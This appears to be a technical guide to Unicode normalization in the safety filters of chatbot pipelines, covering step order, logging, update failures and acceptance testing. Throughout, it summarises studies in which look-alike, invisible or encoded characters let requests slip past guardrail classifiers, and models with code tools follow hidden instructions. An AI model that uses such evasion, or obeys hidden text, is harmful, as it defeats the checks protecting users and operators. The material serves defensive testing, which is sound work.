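A human moderator needs the direction controls left in the text. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of an Arabic sentence that means "YouTube is a subsidiary of Google", with both company names in Latin letters. If a cleaning step deletes the controls and the moderator's screen lays out the line from left to right, the two names swap places, and the moderator, reading from the right, reads that Google is a subsidiary of YouTube. The model receives the words in the same order with or without the controls,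 so it can still answer correctly, but the moderator may mark that answer as wrong.

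## Placing normalization in the pipeline

A filter, a model and a human moderator can each need a different version of the same message, so an application has to decide which version each receives. NFKC, for example, helps a filter find words but can change the meaning of the text a model reads.

### Four designs

The least disruptive design normalizes a copy of the text for the filter and leaves the model's input unchanged. *Institutional Books* (2026), a project that cleans scanned text, similarly uses two levels of normalization. Its "soft" normalization applies NFC and removes zero-width spaces but keeps ligatures, accents and curly quotes. Its "hard" normalization adds NFKC, converts every quotation mark to ASCII and flattens line breaks. The software uses the hard version only to decide whether two passages match, and never stores it or shows it to readers.

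A filter can search a hard-normalized copy in the same way, but anything the copying step deletes can reach the model unchecked.

Sending the same normalized text to the filter and the model's tokenizer removes the difference between their inputs. *A Word-Level Digital Reader of the Prasthanatrayi with Sankara's Bhasya* (2026) describes a reading aid for Sanskrit scripture that applies one normalizer to its dictionary and to the text in the browser, so that every word a reader selects matches its dictionary entry exactly. The project treats this agreement as an invariant. When a filter and a model share a normalizer, any damage it does to the text affects both, which makes NFC a reasonable shared step and NFKC a poor one for most chatbots. Even with shared normalization, the model may understand a look-alike spelling that the filter doesn't recognize.

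A filter can instead check both the raw and the normalized text and act if either one breaks the policy. This catches problems that are visible in only one version, but it can also increase false alarms. If each check wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless messages, the two together flag between 1 and 2 percent. Skipping the second check when the versions are identical avoids most of the extra computation on plain English traffic. The extra false alarms then fall on messages that normalization changes, which are more common in some languages than in others.

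The remaining design draws the text as an image and reads it back with optical character recognition (OCR). *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations* (2023) credits the proposal to Boucher and colleagues and says it filters out some invisible characters and near-identical look-alikes. It also reports that off-the-shelf OCR has trouble with visibly altered text that people can still read. *When Vision Fails* (2023) shows that altered text can also mislead systems that read rendered images. A hidden instruction does not appear in the image at all, as with Microsoft's email check.

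| Design | What it closes | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized copy for the filter | Misses caused by spelling variants that the conversion covers | Text that the copy loses but the model receives | Little computing, some false alarms |
| Same normalized text for both | Differences introduced before the text reaches either one | Differences between tokenizers and in reading ability | Lost distinctions affect the model's answer |
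| Raw and normalized text | Problems visible in either copy | Variants that neither copy makes recognizable | Up to twice the classification work, more false alarms |
| OCR of rendered text | Many invisible characters and close look-alikes | Hidden text that the model can still read | Rendering, recognition errors and dependence on fonts |

For a general chatbot, the best default combines the first two designs. The application applies NFC and the invisible-character policy to the text that the filter and the model both receive, and the filter makes its own NFKC copy for searching. It is worthwhile for the filter to judge the shared text too when a missed detection would do serious harm. OCR is better suited to settings where a person will act on what they see, such as email, than to being the only check in front of a model.

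### An order for the steps

Changing the order of the cleaning steps can change the result. The following order suits the combined design.

1. Check the encoding. Every later step works on code points, so a decoding mistake spoils them all. If a program reads the UTF-8 bytes of "café" as Latin-1, it gets "cafÃ©", which is valid Unicode that no normalization form will repair. This is also the place to decode HTML codes for accented letters, if the model will receive the letters themselves.
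2. Record unusual characters. The next steps delete or convert them, and with them the evidence that something was odd.
3. Apply the invisible-character policy. A stray zero-width space between an e and its accent would otherwise prevent NFC from combining them.
4. Apply the chosen normalization forms, which are NFC for the shared text and NFKC for the search copy.
5. Test for look-alikes. This comes after NFKC so that the skeleton doesn't turn a long s into an f.
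6. Classify the text. *Unvalidated Trust* recommends treating transformed content as untrusted until a system has classified it again. If a later component rewrites the message, the filter therefore needs to check the new version.

For example, a menu heading might read "ﬁsh café" and end with the flag of Wales. It contains a single-character "ﬁ" ligature, a separate accent after the e, two spaces and a flag made of seven code points.

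| Step | Code points in the model's copy | Code points in the filter's copy | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the encoding | 17 | 17 | 41 bytes of valid UTF-8 decode to 17 code points |
| Record unusual characters | 17 | 17 | The record lists one ligature, one separate accent and six tag characters |
| Apply the invisible-character policy | 17 | 17 | The tag characters form a valid flag, so they stay |
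| Apply the normalization forms | 16 | 17 | Both forms combine the e and the accent, and NFKC also splits the ligature |
| Test for look-alikes | 16 | 17 | A temporary skeleton of 12 code points separates the accent and drops the tag characters |
| Classify | 16 | 17 | The classifier judges the text, and the model receives it if it passes |

Searching the original string for "fish" and the four-character "café" finds neither word. The same search finds only "café" in the NFC copy and both words in the NFKC copy.

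The filter's copy still has 17 code points after normalization because splitting the ligature added one and combining the accent removed one. A monitoring program that compared only the lengths would report no change.

If step 3 used AWS's sample code as its policy, the model's copy would have ten code points and a plain black flag.

### Why training text needs different treatment

Developers who train their own classifier also have to decide whether to normalize its training data. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (Mady, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested both choices on detectors that judge whether AI or a person wrote an English text. These detectors have a different task from safety filters but face the same Unicode problems.

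The researchers trained their detectors on about 1.55 million texts, half written by humans and half by AI. About a third came from RAID, a benchmark that includes several altered versions of the same texts. Some versions have look-alike letters, zero-width spaces or extra whitespace, while others have changes such as paraphrasing.

Normalization turned the first three kinds back into the originals. The deduplication program then discarded them as duplicates, so the detector lost its examples of altered characters. In a sample of 1,892 RAID texts, 1,223 distinct ones remained, a loss of 35.4 percent.

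The team then compared raw and normalized text at each stage, using a hidden test set of 672,000 texts. The table shows the results for detectors that did not use the study's handcrafted language features, at a setting that wrongly flagged 1 percent of human-written texts.

| Training text | Text at use | AI texts detected overall | Unaltered AI texts detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | Normalized | 96.57% | 96.98% |
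| Normalized | Normalized | 94.52% | 95.44% |
| Raw | Raw | 93.78% | 97.17% |
| Normalized | Raw | 79.48% | 95.28% |

Almost all the difference came from look-alike letters and zero-width spaces. When trained on normalized text but run on raw text, the detector caught 11.05 percent of AI texts with look-alike letters and 1.12 percent of those with zero-width spaces. The best combination caught 96.98 percent of each.

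The paper attributes that increase to normalizing at use, but in the table the 96.98 percent belongs to a detector that also had raw training data. The detector trained on normalized text found 95.44 percent of unaltered texts when its input was normalized. Normalization restores the altered texts exactly, so that detector should do about as well on them. Normalizing at use probably accounts for nearly all of the gain, then.

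The small remaining advantage of raw training data could be noise. Three training runs of one setup differed by up to 10.68 percentage points on this measure, and each result in the table comes from a single run. The 14-point advantage of raw training when the input was also raw is harder to dismiss as noise, although some of it may come from having more training texts. In practice, raw training data therefore helps most when a message skips the normalization step.

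Mady and colleagues found the same pattern in Fast-DetectGPT, a detector with a different tokenizer and no trained classifier, so developers may be able to improve an existing detector without retraining it. On two other benchmarks with no altered characters, normalizing text when running the detectors made no measurable difference to how well they ranked texts.

A safety filter should benefit for the same reason, because the restored text doesn't depend on what the classifier is looking for, but the percentages don't carry over. Many safety datasets may contain few altered examples, in which case leaving the data raw preserves little and the developer has to add altered examples. Duplicate removal should then compare the original strings, because comparing hard-normalized copies, which suits a book collection, would delete the examples the classifier needs.

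The study's cleaning procedure is also a poor model for a multilingual service. It removes every accent and every character in Unicode's format category, so the menu heading would become "fish cafe" with a black flag, or 11 code points. In Hindi, removing combining marks would delete some of the vowels. Mady and colleagues describe the procedure as idempotent, but it deletes invisible characters after applying NFC, so a Korean syllable stored letter by letter with a zero-width space inside it would change again on a second run. They limit their claims to English and say that the effect on other scripts is an open question.

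### What Prompt Guard 2 covers

A ready-made classifier may include some protection of its own. Meta introduced one such classifier, Prompt Guard 2, in April 2025 as part of a larger security system described in *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025). Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* lists two versions, with 86 million and 22 million parameters, which both label text as benign or malicious.

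The Prompt Guard 2 model card, which appears below Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) on Hugging Face, says the model uses a modified tokenizer to resist attacks "such as fragmented tokens or inserted whitespace". Meta's *PromptGuard 2* calls the change a "tokenization fix". Neither document explains how the change works or mentions look-alike letters, invisible characters or direction controls. Some of those characters also split words into unusual tokens, so the change might help with them, but engineers shouldn't assume it does.

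The published scores for Prompt Guard don't isolate the effect of the tokenizer. On Meta's private English benchmark, the first version detected 21.2 percent of attacks at a 1 percent false-alarm rate. The larger new version detected 97.5 percent and the smaller one 88.7 percent. Meta credits the increase to a new training objective, which penalizes overconfident mistakes on harmless text.

Prompt Guard 2 is also narrower in scope than a general safety filter. It is meant to detect explicit attempts to override a model's earlier instructions, whether or not the request is harmful, and not dangerous questions without such an attempt. Meta dropped an earlier label for text that might cause a model to follow instructions unintentionally, because the category was too broad to be useful. Meta also warns in the model card that attackers may develop methods to get past the classifier.

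Meta evaluated attack detection in English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. None of these uses the Arabic or Cyrillic script, so the results provide little evidence of how well detection handles Persian joiners or Russian words that resemble English ones. The smaller model is also limited by its base model, which had no multilingual training.

Both versions read at most 512 tokens at a time, and Meta advises developers to split longer texts into segments. Normalization should come before the split because altered text often takes more tokens, so a sentence that would fit in one segment may end up in two. A cut can also separate an e from its accent. Overlapping segments reduce the chance of splitting a sentence that makes sense only as a whole.

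The modified tokenizer helps only if the deployed model still uses it. Manacá-1B lost its normalizer when it was converted to another file format, so a team that converts Prompt Guard 2 should compare token IDs before and after. It is safest to clean the text before it reaches the classifier and treat the classifier's own resistance as a second layer.

### What to log

Good logs let an engineer find out later which text each component judged. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes three measurements for spotting altered text: the differences between the raw and normalized versions, the number of tokens per character, and the number of invisible characters. It is a position paper and does not establish how many misses or false alarms these measurements would cause.

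The log entry for the menu heading could look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Length received | 17 code points |
| Changed by NFC | Positions 8 and 9, U+0065 U+0301 to U+00E9 |
| Changed only by NFKC | Position 1, U+FB01 to U+0066 U+0069 |
| Invisible characters | Six tag characters in a valid flag, none misplaced |
| Tokens per character | One value before normalization and one after |
| Versions | Cleaning code, Unicode data, look-alike data and tokenizer |

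Listing the affected positions gives an investigator more information than a single "text changed" flag, because an accented name and a paragraph full of decorative letters would both trigger that flag.

Tokens per character is the hardest of the three measurements to interpret. With the invented vocabulary from the café example, the four-character "café" takes one token, or 0.25 tokens per character, and the five-character version takes four, or 0.8. A fixed limit between those values would catch the unusual spelling, but it could also flag ordinary text in a language that the tokenizer splits into many tokens.

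Comparing the ratio before and after normalization avoids much of this problem. Ordinary Persian text may need many tokens, but if normalization barely changes the text, the count stays about the same. A large drop suggests that unusual encoding caused the high count. The comparison misses look-alikes that normalization does not change, so the log should also record skeleton matches.

Zhang and colleagues want applications to collect such measurements for user input, retrieved documents and the assembled prompt. Each entry should name its source, because a sudden increase in invisible characters from one website calls for a different response than the same increase across all customers.

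Raw message logs can contain private information, so a service can log counts and changed code points for all traffic and keep the full text only where its privacy rules allow. If it keeps the original text, it doesn't need to store the normalized copies, because it can recreate them with the recorded software versions.

### How a working design fails later

Updating a Unicode library can change what a cleaning step removes, even if the step's settings stay the same. *Invisible Text Scanner*, from the AI security company Protect AI, documents a filter that removes format, control, private-use and unassigned characters. Which characters count as unassigned depends on the software's Unicode version. The scanner would delete an emoji that is too new for the installed version, then keep the same emoji once someone updated the library.

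The control category causes a different problem because it includes tabs and line breaks. A program that followed the description literally would join the last word of one line to the first word of the next. Adding a harmless two-line menu to the test set would show whether the installed version does this.

Unicode updates can also affect text that has already been normalized. The Unicode Consortium's *Stability Policy for the Unicode Standard* warns that if a program normalizes a string containing characters newer than its Unicode data, the result may not be normalized under a later version of Unicode. One reason is that the program can't sort a new accent among the others if it doesn't recognize the character as an accent.

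The Unicode Consortium's *Public Review Issue #95* proposed a stricter procedure whose output would be the same under every version of Unicode, past or future. To ensure this, the program would stop with an error when it found an unassigned code point. That is sensible for permanent user names, but it would make a chatbot reject a customer's message because of one new emoji. For a chatbot, recording the unassigned character and continuing is a better choice, as long as the filter and the model receive the same result.

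Teams can avoid many such surprises by updating the Unicode data in all their components together and rerunning the inventory tests before release. They need to recompute stored word lists at the same time. If components have to run different versions for a while, the application should normalize the text once and pass on the result, so that the components don't each work from the original.

Changing the serving engine carries a similar risk, because some engines skip the NFC step that a model's configuration specifies. Korean text stored letter by letter then takes many more tokens, according to *Inference-Engine Fingerprinting Attacks are Practical*. An application that always applies NFC itself avoids this problem.

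Some text never goes through the cleaning step. AWS's *Prompt injection security* tells customers to validate and sanitize all user input before it reaches the company's model service or the tokenizer. An assistant also reads emails, search results and replies from other software, and these need the same treatment. In Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components*, a travel assistant scans a web page before adding it to the model's context and drops the page if the scan finds an attack. In case the scan misses one, a separate check looks for assistant behavior that departs from the user's request.

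Saved text can bypass a newer policy. *Unvalidated Trust* points out that cached content can return to a system without another evaluation. If a company starts removing misplaced tag characters today, documents it indexed last month still contain them. It can either clean the whole index again or clean each document on retrieval. The application also needs a final check on the assembled prompt, because joining normalized pieces can produce text that isn't normalized.

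The model's output needs its own check. In its guidance on encoded text, AWS argues that checking the final content avoids the overhead and false alarms of extensive input processing, but warns that the model's reply can also be encoded. An output filter therefore needs the same cleaning steps as an input filter. It should run them on every reply, because a cleaning step triggered by a detector skips whatever the detector misses. In *StegoGuard-LM* (Dimgba and Williams, 2026), automatic rewriting stopped 103 of 104 hidden messages in model output when it always ran, but only one when a detector had to trigger it.

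An output check also comes too late if the assistant acts before it replies. To delete an email, an assistant sends a command to the mail program, and the user may see only a short confirmation afterwards. The filter has to examine that command before the mail program receives it.

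## Measuring whether the gap is closed

Repeating the inventory tests after a fix confirms that the filter and the model receive the intended code points. It doesn't show whether the filter recognizes the text or has started flagging Persian messages that it used to pass. To find out, the engineer has to test whole messages and keep four measurements separate.

| Question | What to count |
|---|---|
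| Does the filter still flag the altered text? | Misses among altered harmful requests |
| Does the model still understand it? | Replies that address the real request, including refusals |
| Does the model comply? | Replies that provide what the policy forbids |
| Does the filter flag harmless text with the same characters? | False alarms among altered harmless messages |

Most published tests cover only part of this. *Broken Tokens?* and Wood's contract tests measured understanding. Kochavi and Wolstencroft reported 99 percent detection for Microsoft's email protection, but that figure covers all its layers together.

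### How the measurements combine

An altered request does harm only if the filter misses it, the model understands it and the model complies. The probability of all three is:

P(harm) = P(missed) × P(understood, given missed) × P(complied, given missed and understood)

A harmless example is the office assistant that must not discuss the staff café before opening day. Suppose testers send 1,000 altered questions about the menu to each of two assistants and get these results, which are invented.

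| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the filter misses | 600 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 |
| Missed questions the model understands | 120 of 600 | 95 of 100 |
| Understood questions the model answers | 30 of 120 | 76 of 95 |
| Calculation | 0.60 × 0.20 × 0.25 | 0.10 × 0.95 × 0.80 |
| Share of questions that reveal the menu | 3% | 7.6% |

Assistant A's filter misses six times as many questions, but assistant A reveals the menu less than half as often, so a company that compared only the miss rates would choose the wrong assistant.

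The miss rate still matters because assistant A's good result comes mainly from a model that can't read most of the questions. If the company keeps the same filter but switches to a model that understands 90 percent of the missed questions and answers a quarter of those, the number of leaks rises from 30 to 135.

Multiplying the filter's miss rate by the model's rate of understanding, when the two come from separate tests, can give a badly wrong estimate of how many questions get past the filter and make sense to the model. Suppose half the questions contain one look-alike letter and the other half use decorative lettering throughout. The filter catches every question in the first half and misses every one in the second, while the model understands only the first half. Both rates are 50 percent, so the estimate is 25 percent, but the true share is zero. If the filter instead missed the first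 half and caught the second, the estimate would still be 25 percent, but the true share would be 50 percent. The engineer therefore has to run the filter and the model on the same questions and match the results question by question.

### When a low harm rate means poor reading

*Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, 2026) separated understanding from compliance. The study used 300 harmful English requests, each in a plain version and six altered ones, or 2,100 prompts in total. Five open-weight models with about three to nine billion parameters, and no filter in front of them, produced 10,500 responses.

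A simple rule labelled empty replies and short refusals, and a much larger language model labelled the rest. The labels were harmful compliance, safe response, failure to understand, and indeterminate (for empty or garbled replies). The table leaves out the indeterminate replies and three of the altered versions.

| Version of the request | Harmful compliance | Safe response | Failure to understand |
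|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 22.87% | 76.87% | 0.27% |
| Look-alike characters | 16.87% | 76.33% | 6.33% |
| Invisible characters | 17.20% | 82.13% | 0.67% |
| Encoded text, which the model had to decode | 0.13% | 32.93% | 65.60% |

Scoring only whether the model refused gives a misleading result for the last row. Every other response counts as a failure, so encoded text looks like the greatest danger, although only 2 of 1,500 responses gave harmful help. Counting everything except harmful help as a success makes encoding look like an excellent defence, when the models mostly didn't know what the request was. Mistral 7B, for example, answered one harmful request with a recipe for tomato sauce and another with instructions for folding a paper airplane.

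Maddula also looked at how the models answered encoded versions of the 343 plain requests that had drawn harmful answers. None of the new answers were harmful, but mostly because the models failed to understand the request (299 responses), not because they showed better judgment. Of the rest, 34 were safe and 10 were indeterminate.

Reading ability also varied between the models. Gemma 3 4B failed to understand 96.33 percent of the encoded requests, compared with 16.33 percent for Gemma 2 9B. The larger model also gave safe responses to 83 percent of them, so better reading doesn't necessarily lead to more harmful answers. But a low rate of harmful answers from models that read the requests poorly is little evidence of how safe the next model will be.

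Another problem with the averages is that Mistral 7B produced 1,053 of the study's 1,232 harmful answers. The results look different when it is analyzed separately from the other four models.

| Version of the request | Harmful answers from Mistral 7B, out of 300 | Harmful answers from the other four models, out of 1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 273 | 70 |
| Look-alike characters | 176 | 77 |
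| Invisible characters | 247 | 11 |
| Encoded text | 0 | 2 |

The overall decrease with look-alikes came entirely from Mistral 7B, and none of the other four models changed significantly. With invisible characters, those four gave far fewer harmful answers, mainly because the two Gemma models responded safely more often. The overall rates for the two kinds of character, 16.87 and 17.20 percent, are almost the same but have different causes.

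The study didn't include harmless requests as controls, so its results don't show why the Gemma models became safer. The models may have recognized more of the harmful requests, or they may refuse any request that contains strange characters, even a harmless one. The altered versions also differed from the plain ones in other small ways, such as added emoji or wording, so Maddula doesn't attribute the differences in results to the characters alone.

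The labels are least reliable where a model seems not to have understood. A human annotator agreed with 93 of 100 randomly chosen labels, but with only 15 of 25 chosen from responses labeled safe or "failure to understand" on the three most heavily altered versions. The annotator checked 29 "failure to understand" labels on those versions and found that two belonged to harmful answers. At that rate, the 2,048 such labels would include about 140 harmful answers, almost twice the 74 that the study recorded on those versions. A sample of 29 is much too small for a reliable estimate, but the result is a good reason to have people check this category.

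Empty replies need checking too. Maddula tested a sixth model, GPT-OSS 20B, which returned 490 empty replies, including one for every encoded request. After Maddula removed the length limit and reran 46 prompts, the model answered all 46. Maddula left the model out of the main results. Under a score that counted only harmful answers, it would have appeared to behave perfectly on encoded text because the length limit was set wrong.

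### Hidden instructions and tool access

An assistant that can run code may be able to read text that the model can't read on its own. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested this in March with 30 trivia questions. Each question had a visible correct answer and an instruction, in invisible characters, to give a different one. The hidden instructions were harmless, so the test measured whether models would follow text that people can't see, not whether they would do something dangerous.

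Graves collected 8,308 outputs from five models, with and without a tool for running Python code. The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) contained either no hint, a note that hidden characters were present, or full rules for reading them. Another condition combined the full rules with a more aggressive hidden instruction.

| Model | Followed the hidden instruction without the tool | Followed it with the tool |
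|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

These averages combine all the hint conditions, and the hints had a large effect. Without a hint, each model followed at most 1.1 percent of the hidden instructions when it had no tool, and between 0 and 11 percent when it had one. With both the tool and a hint, Claude Opus 4 reached 100 percent for one of the two kinds of hidden text. Graves points out that an attacker who controls only a web page or an email can't add hints to the system prompt. The figures without hints are therefore the better guide to such attacks, while the figures with hints show what a model can do when something else in the application helps it.

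Aggressive wording reduced the rate from 32.0 to 23.9 percent for Claude Opus 4 and from 11.8 to 6.1 percent for GPT-5.2, but raised it from 43.7 to 59.6 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the aggressive wording always came with the full rules, while the figures for neutral wording apparently average all three levels of hint. The extra help may explain the increase for Sonnet, but not the decreases for the other two models, which probably did become more suspicious.

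Only the study's controls, which were the same questions without hidden text, made it possible to estimate the automatic grader's error. The grader marked 62 to 90 percent of the control answers as correct, and Graves attributes the lower scores with the tool to long replies that the grader failed to match.

All five models are old, so the percentages are a starting point for comparison and don't predict how a current model would do. Graves published the test cases and code, and a team can run them on its own model with the tools it has in production, since a test in a plain chat window would miss most of the effect.

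### Published miss rates of filters

*Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025) tested six filters and found that most missed a large share of altered text, though miss rates varied widely between filters.

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) later tested seven filters on prompt injection in English and also counted false alarms. Shire and Kim count an attack as successful if it gets past the filter, and say that this does not establish harm. Their harmless test prompts discuss subjects such as computer security and system prompts, so a filter can easily mistake them for attacks. The table shows the four ready-made filters at their default settings.

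| Filter | Attacks caught in the main test | Altered attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-PI | 94% | 97% | 80% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 86% | 91% | 22% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 42% | 48% | 18% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 37% | 32% | 15% |

Prompt Guard 2 missed about two thirds of the altered attacks, but it missed almost as many in the main test, so most of those misses would remain even if normalization worked perfectly. Some probably occur because Meta built the filter to catch explicit attempts to override instructions, and the test includes other kinds of attack.

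The first two columns are only roughly comparable because the 405 altered attacks are part of the main test, not altered copies of its other attacks. They may have been easier or harder to catch even without the alterations. DeBERTa-PI caught the most altered attacks of the four filters, but the last column shows that it also flagged four out of five harmless prompts. None of the altered items were harmless, so the test doesn't measure how often unusual characters cause false alarms.

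*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) compares fifteen filters on Russian requests, pairing harmful requests with harmless ones on related subjects, such as drugs and pharmacology. It alters both the harmful and the harmless requests in eight ways. Most of the changes are like typing with the wrong keyboard layout, writing Russian in Latin letters or adding symbols, so the results only partly apply to the characters in a normalization gap.

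| Filter | Misses, plain text | Misses, altered text | False alarms, plain text | False alarms, altered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 5% | 13% | 2% | 13% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 8% | 15% | 3% | 5% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 38% | 16% | 7% | 24% |

Llama Guard 4 missed fewer harmful requests when the text was harder to read, but it also raised more false alarms, which suggests that it became more likely to flag any request. Part of the rise in false alarms may come from the test itself, because the plain set included thousands of additional harmless requests. HiveTraceGuard-Pro flagged 1.6 percent of all the plain harmless requests but 5.3 percent of the plain harmless requests that the researchers later altered.

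The researchers work for the company that makes HiveTraceGuard-Pro, and they used this test set while developing it. They also tested the final model on a second set that they had held back. It flagged 40 of the 71 safe replies in that set, or 56 percent, compared with 4 percent in the development set. The held-back replies came from unusual role-play conversations, so the higher rate doesn't predict the rate in ordinary traffic, but it shows that a filter can do well on the set used to develop it and still do poorly on unfamiliar text.

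An extra filter can greatly improve detection without changing the main model. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) describes an AI system that reads security logs. Adding a filter raised detection from 25 to 95 percent for text with look-alike characters and from 40 to 100 percent for text with zero-width characters. The filter wrongly blocked one of 1,000 ordinary log lines, but an engineer can't use that result to estimate false alarms on Persian messages. Median processing time rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds, which might be acceptable for a nightly report but not for a chatbot.

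### False alarms on altered harmless text

Tests of AI-text detectors show how much a study can miss when it alters only one kind of text. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, set nine detectors to flag 1 percent of unaltered human-written texts, then altered both the human and the AI texts. Most earlier studies had altered only the AI texts.

With zero-width characters added, one detector flagged 98 percent of the human texts, and two detectors flagged all 1,440 human texts in a second collection. Altering only the AI texts made the first detector look almost perfect, raising its score for ranking AI texts above human ones from 0.75 to nearly 1.00 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). When both kinds of text contained the extra characters, the score was 0.58, so the detector was mostly reacting to the characters rather than to who wrote the text.

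Shill and Nandi cut the detector's false alarms from 98.5 to 1.0 percent by removing the zero-width characters, without changing its threshold. Look-alike characters required more care, as a comparison of two conversion tables shows.

| | Short table of 47 pairs | Unicode's full look-alike list |
|---|---|---|
| Substituted characters converted | 61.8% | 98.0% |
| Unaltered documents changed | 3% | 15% |
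| Detectors with more false alarms on unaltered human text | None of 9 | 4 of 9 |

The full list converted more look-alikes but also changed ordinary letters such as capital I. An engineer who measured only the share of characters converted would choose the full list. The short table had an advantage because the researchers built it around the substitutions in their test. The percentages won't carry over to safety filters, but the experiment gives a strong reason to alter harmless items in any test.

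All of those texts were in English. In other languages, some characters that look suspicious to an English speaker need no altering. People write Uzbek in both Latin and Cyrillic, and *Post-OCR Correction of Mixed-Script Uzbek Text* (2026) notes that strings mixing the two are ordinary, so the Unicode standard's mixed-script test is a poor warning sign for Uzbek. A classifier can also learn a shortcut in which non-Latin writing alone raises a text's "unsafe" score. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes this shortcut and reports misses and false alarms separately for each language to check for it.

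An average across languages can hide wrong refusals. In *IndicJR* (2026), which included altered harmless requests in South Asian languages, these clustered in particular combinations of model and language. The reason given in some of them was that the user had provided no usable text. A user who got that reply to a readable message would not know what to change.

### Designing an acceptance test

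An acceptance test decides whether a system is ready for release, so the team should set the filter's threshold and the limits for each measurement before seeing the results. A good test for a multilingual chatbot needs several kinds of items.

| Items | Example | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests that break the policy | A question about the embargoed café menu | The filter's and model's normal performance |
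| The same requests with one kind of character changed | The question with a Cyrillic е in "menu" | Extra misses, understanding and compliance |
| Plain harmless messages | A request for a soup recipe | Normal false alarms |
| The same messages with the same changes | The request with a Cyrillic е in "recipe" | False alarms caused by the change |
| Natural messages with unusual characters | Persian joiners, mixed-script Uzbek, Hebrew with direction controls, flag emoji | False alarms and damage to ordinary text |

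Changing one thing at a time avoids the uncertainty in Maddula's comparisons. Tests that combine changes belong in a separate group, after the single ones. A word list or a judge can enforce the café embargo as a stand-in policy, so the team can test most of the pipeline without harmful text. But a classifier trained to recognize dangerous requests won't flag a question about soup, so testing it requires real examples from a dataset with controlled access.

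During the test, the filter should judge every item and the model should answer every item, including those the filter flagged. This gives the team the figures for the probability calculation and shows what would have happened if the filter had missed a request. The model should have the same tools, system prompt and length limits as in the released product, but the tools should work on test data. People should check a sample of every label, because *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that automated judges still need human oversight, especially when harm is subtle.

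Testing each question in both plain and altered form lets the team separate the effect of the altered characters from the filter's other mistakes. In this invented example, a filter judges 300 forbidden questions in both forms.

| | Altered version flagged | Altered version missed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain version flagged | 270 | 18 |
| Plain version missed | 3 | 9 |

The filter misses 12 plain questions and 27 altered ones, so the miss rate rises from 4 to 9 percent. Only the 21 pairs with different results provide evidence about the change. If the characters had no effect, each of those pairs would be equally likely to go either way. A split at least as uneven as the observed 18 to 3 would then happen about 0.15 percent of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. This calculation is the exact McNemar test, which Maddula used to compare harmful answers to plain and altered requests.

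Every rate also needs a confidence interval, a range of values that fit the data reasonably well, because a perfect score on a small test is weaker evidence than it seems. The table gives 95 percent intervals calculated with the Wilson method, which Graves also used.

| Result | Upper end of the interval for the true miss rate |
|---|---|
| No misses in 50 items | 7.1% |
| No misses in 300 items | 1.3% |
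| No misses in 1,000 items | 0.4% |

To get the upper end of the interval below 1 percent, a team needs at least 381 items with no misses. Ten altered copies of one question don't count as ten independent items, because a filter that misses one will often miss the others. Maddula had 1,500 responses for each version but only 300 original requests, so calculated the intervals by resampling whole requests with all their responses.

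The team should report each combination of language and character family separately, much as *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports false refusals by language. Five character families and ten languages give 50 results, and two or three of the 95 percent intervals will miss the true value by chance. A single bad result is a reason to test that combination again with new items before changing the filter.

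New test items also guard against inflated scores from a filter that was trained on the old ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), which evaluated ten filter models, reports a 57.2 percent drop in performance on prompts that did not come from public benchmarks. Oblakov and colleagues' filter caught 99.9 percent of attacks in a Russian prompt-injection set, but they found that at least 27.1 percent of the set overlapped the filter's training data. A private test set that the team uses only for release decisions, with some new items each time, gives a more reliable result.

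The team should rerun the whole test after any change to the model, the filter, the Unicode data or the serving engine. A new model can turn harmless misses into harmful ones, as it did for assistant A, even if the filter's scores stay the same. Keeping part of the old test set makes the runs comparable, and saving the result for each item lets an engineer find the messages whose results changed. If the only new failures after an update are harmless Persian questions, the engineer can start by checking the rule for joiners.
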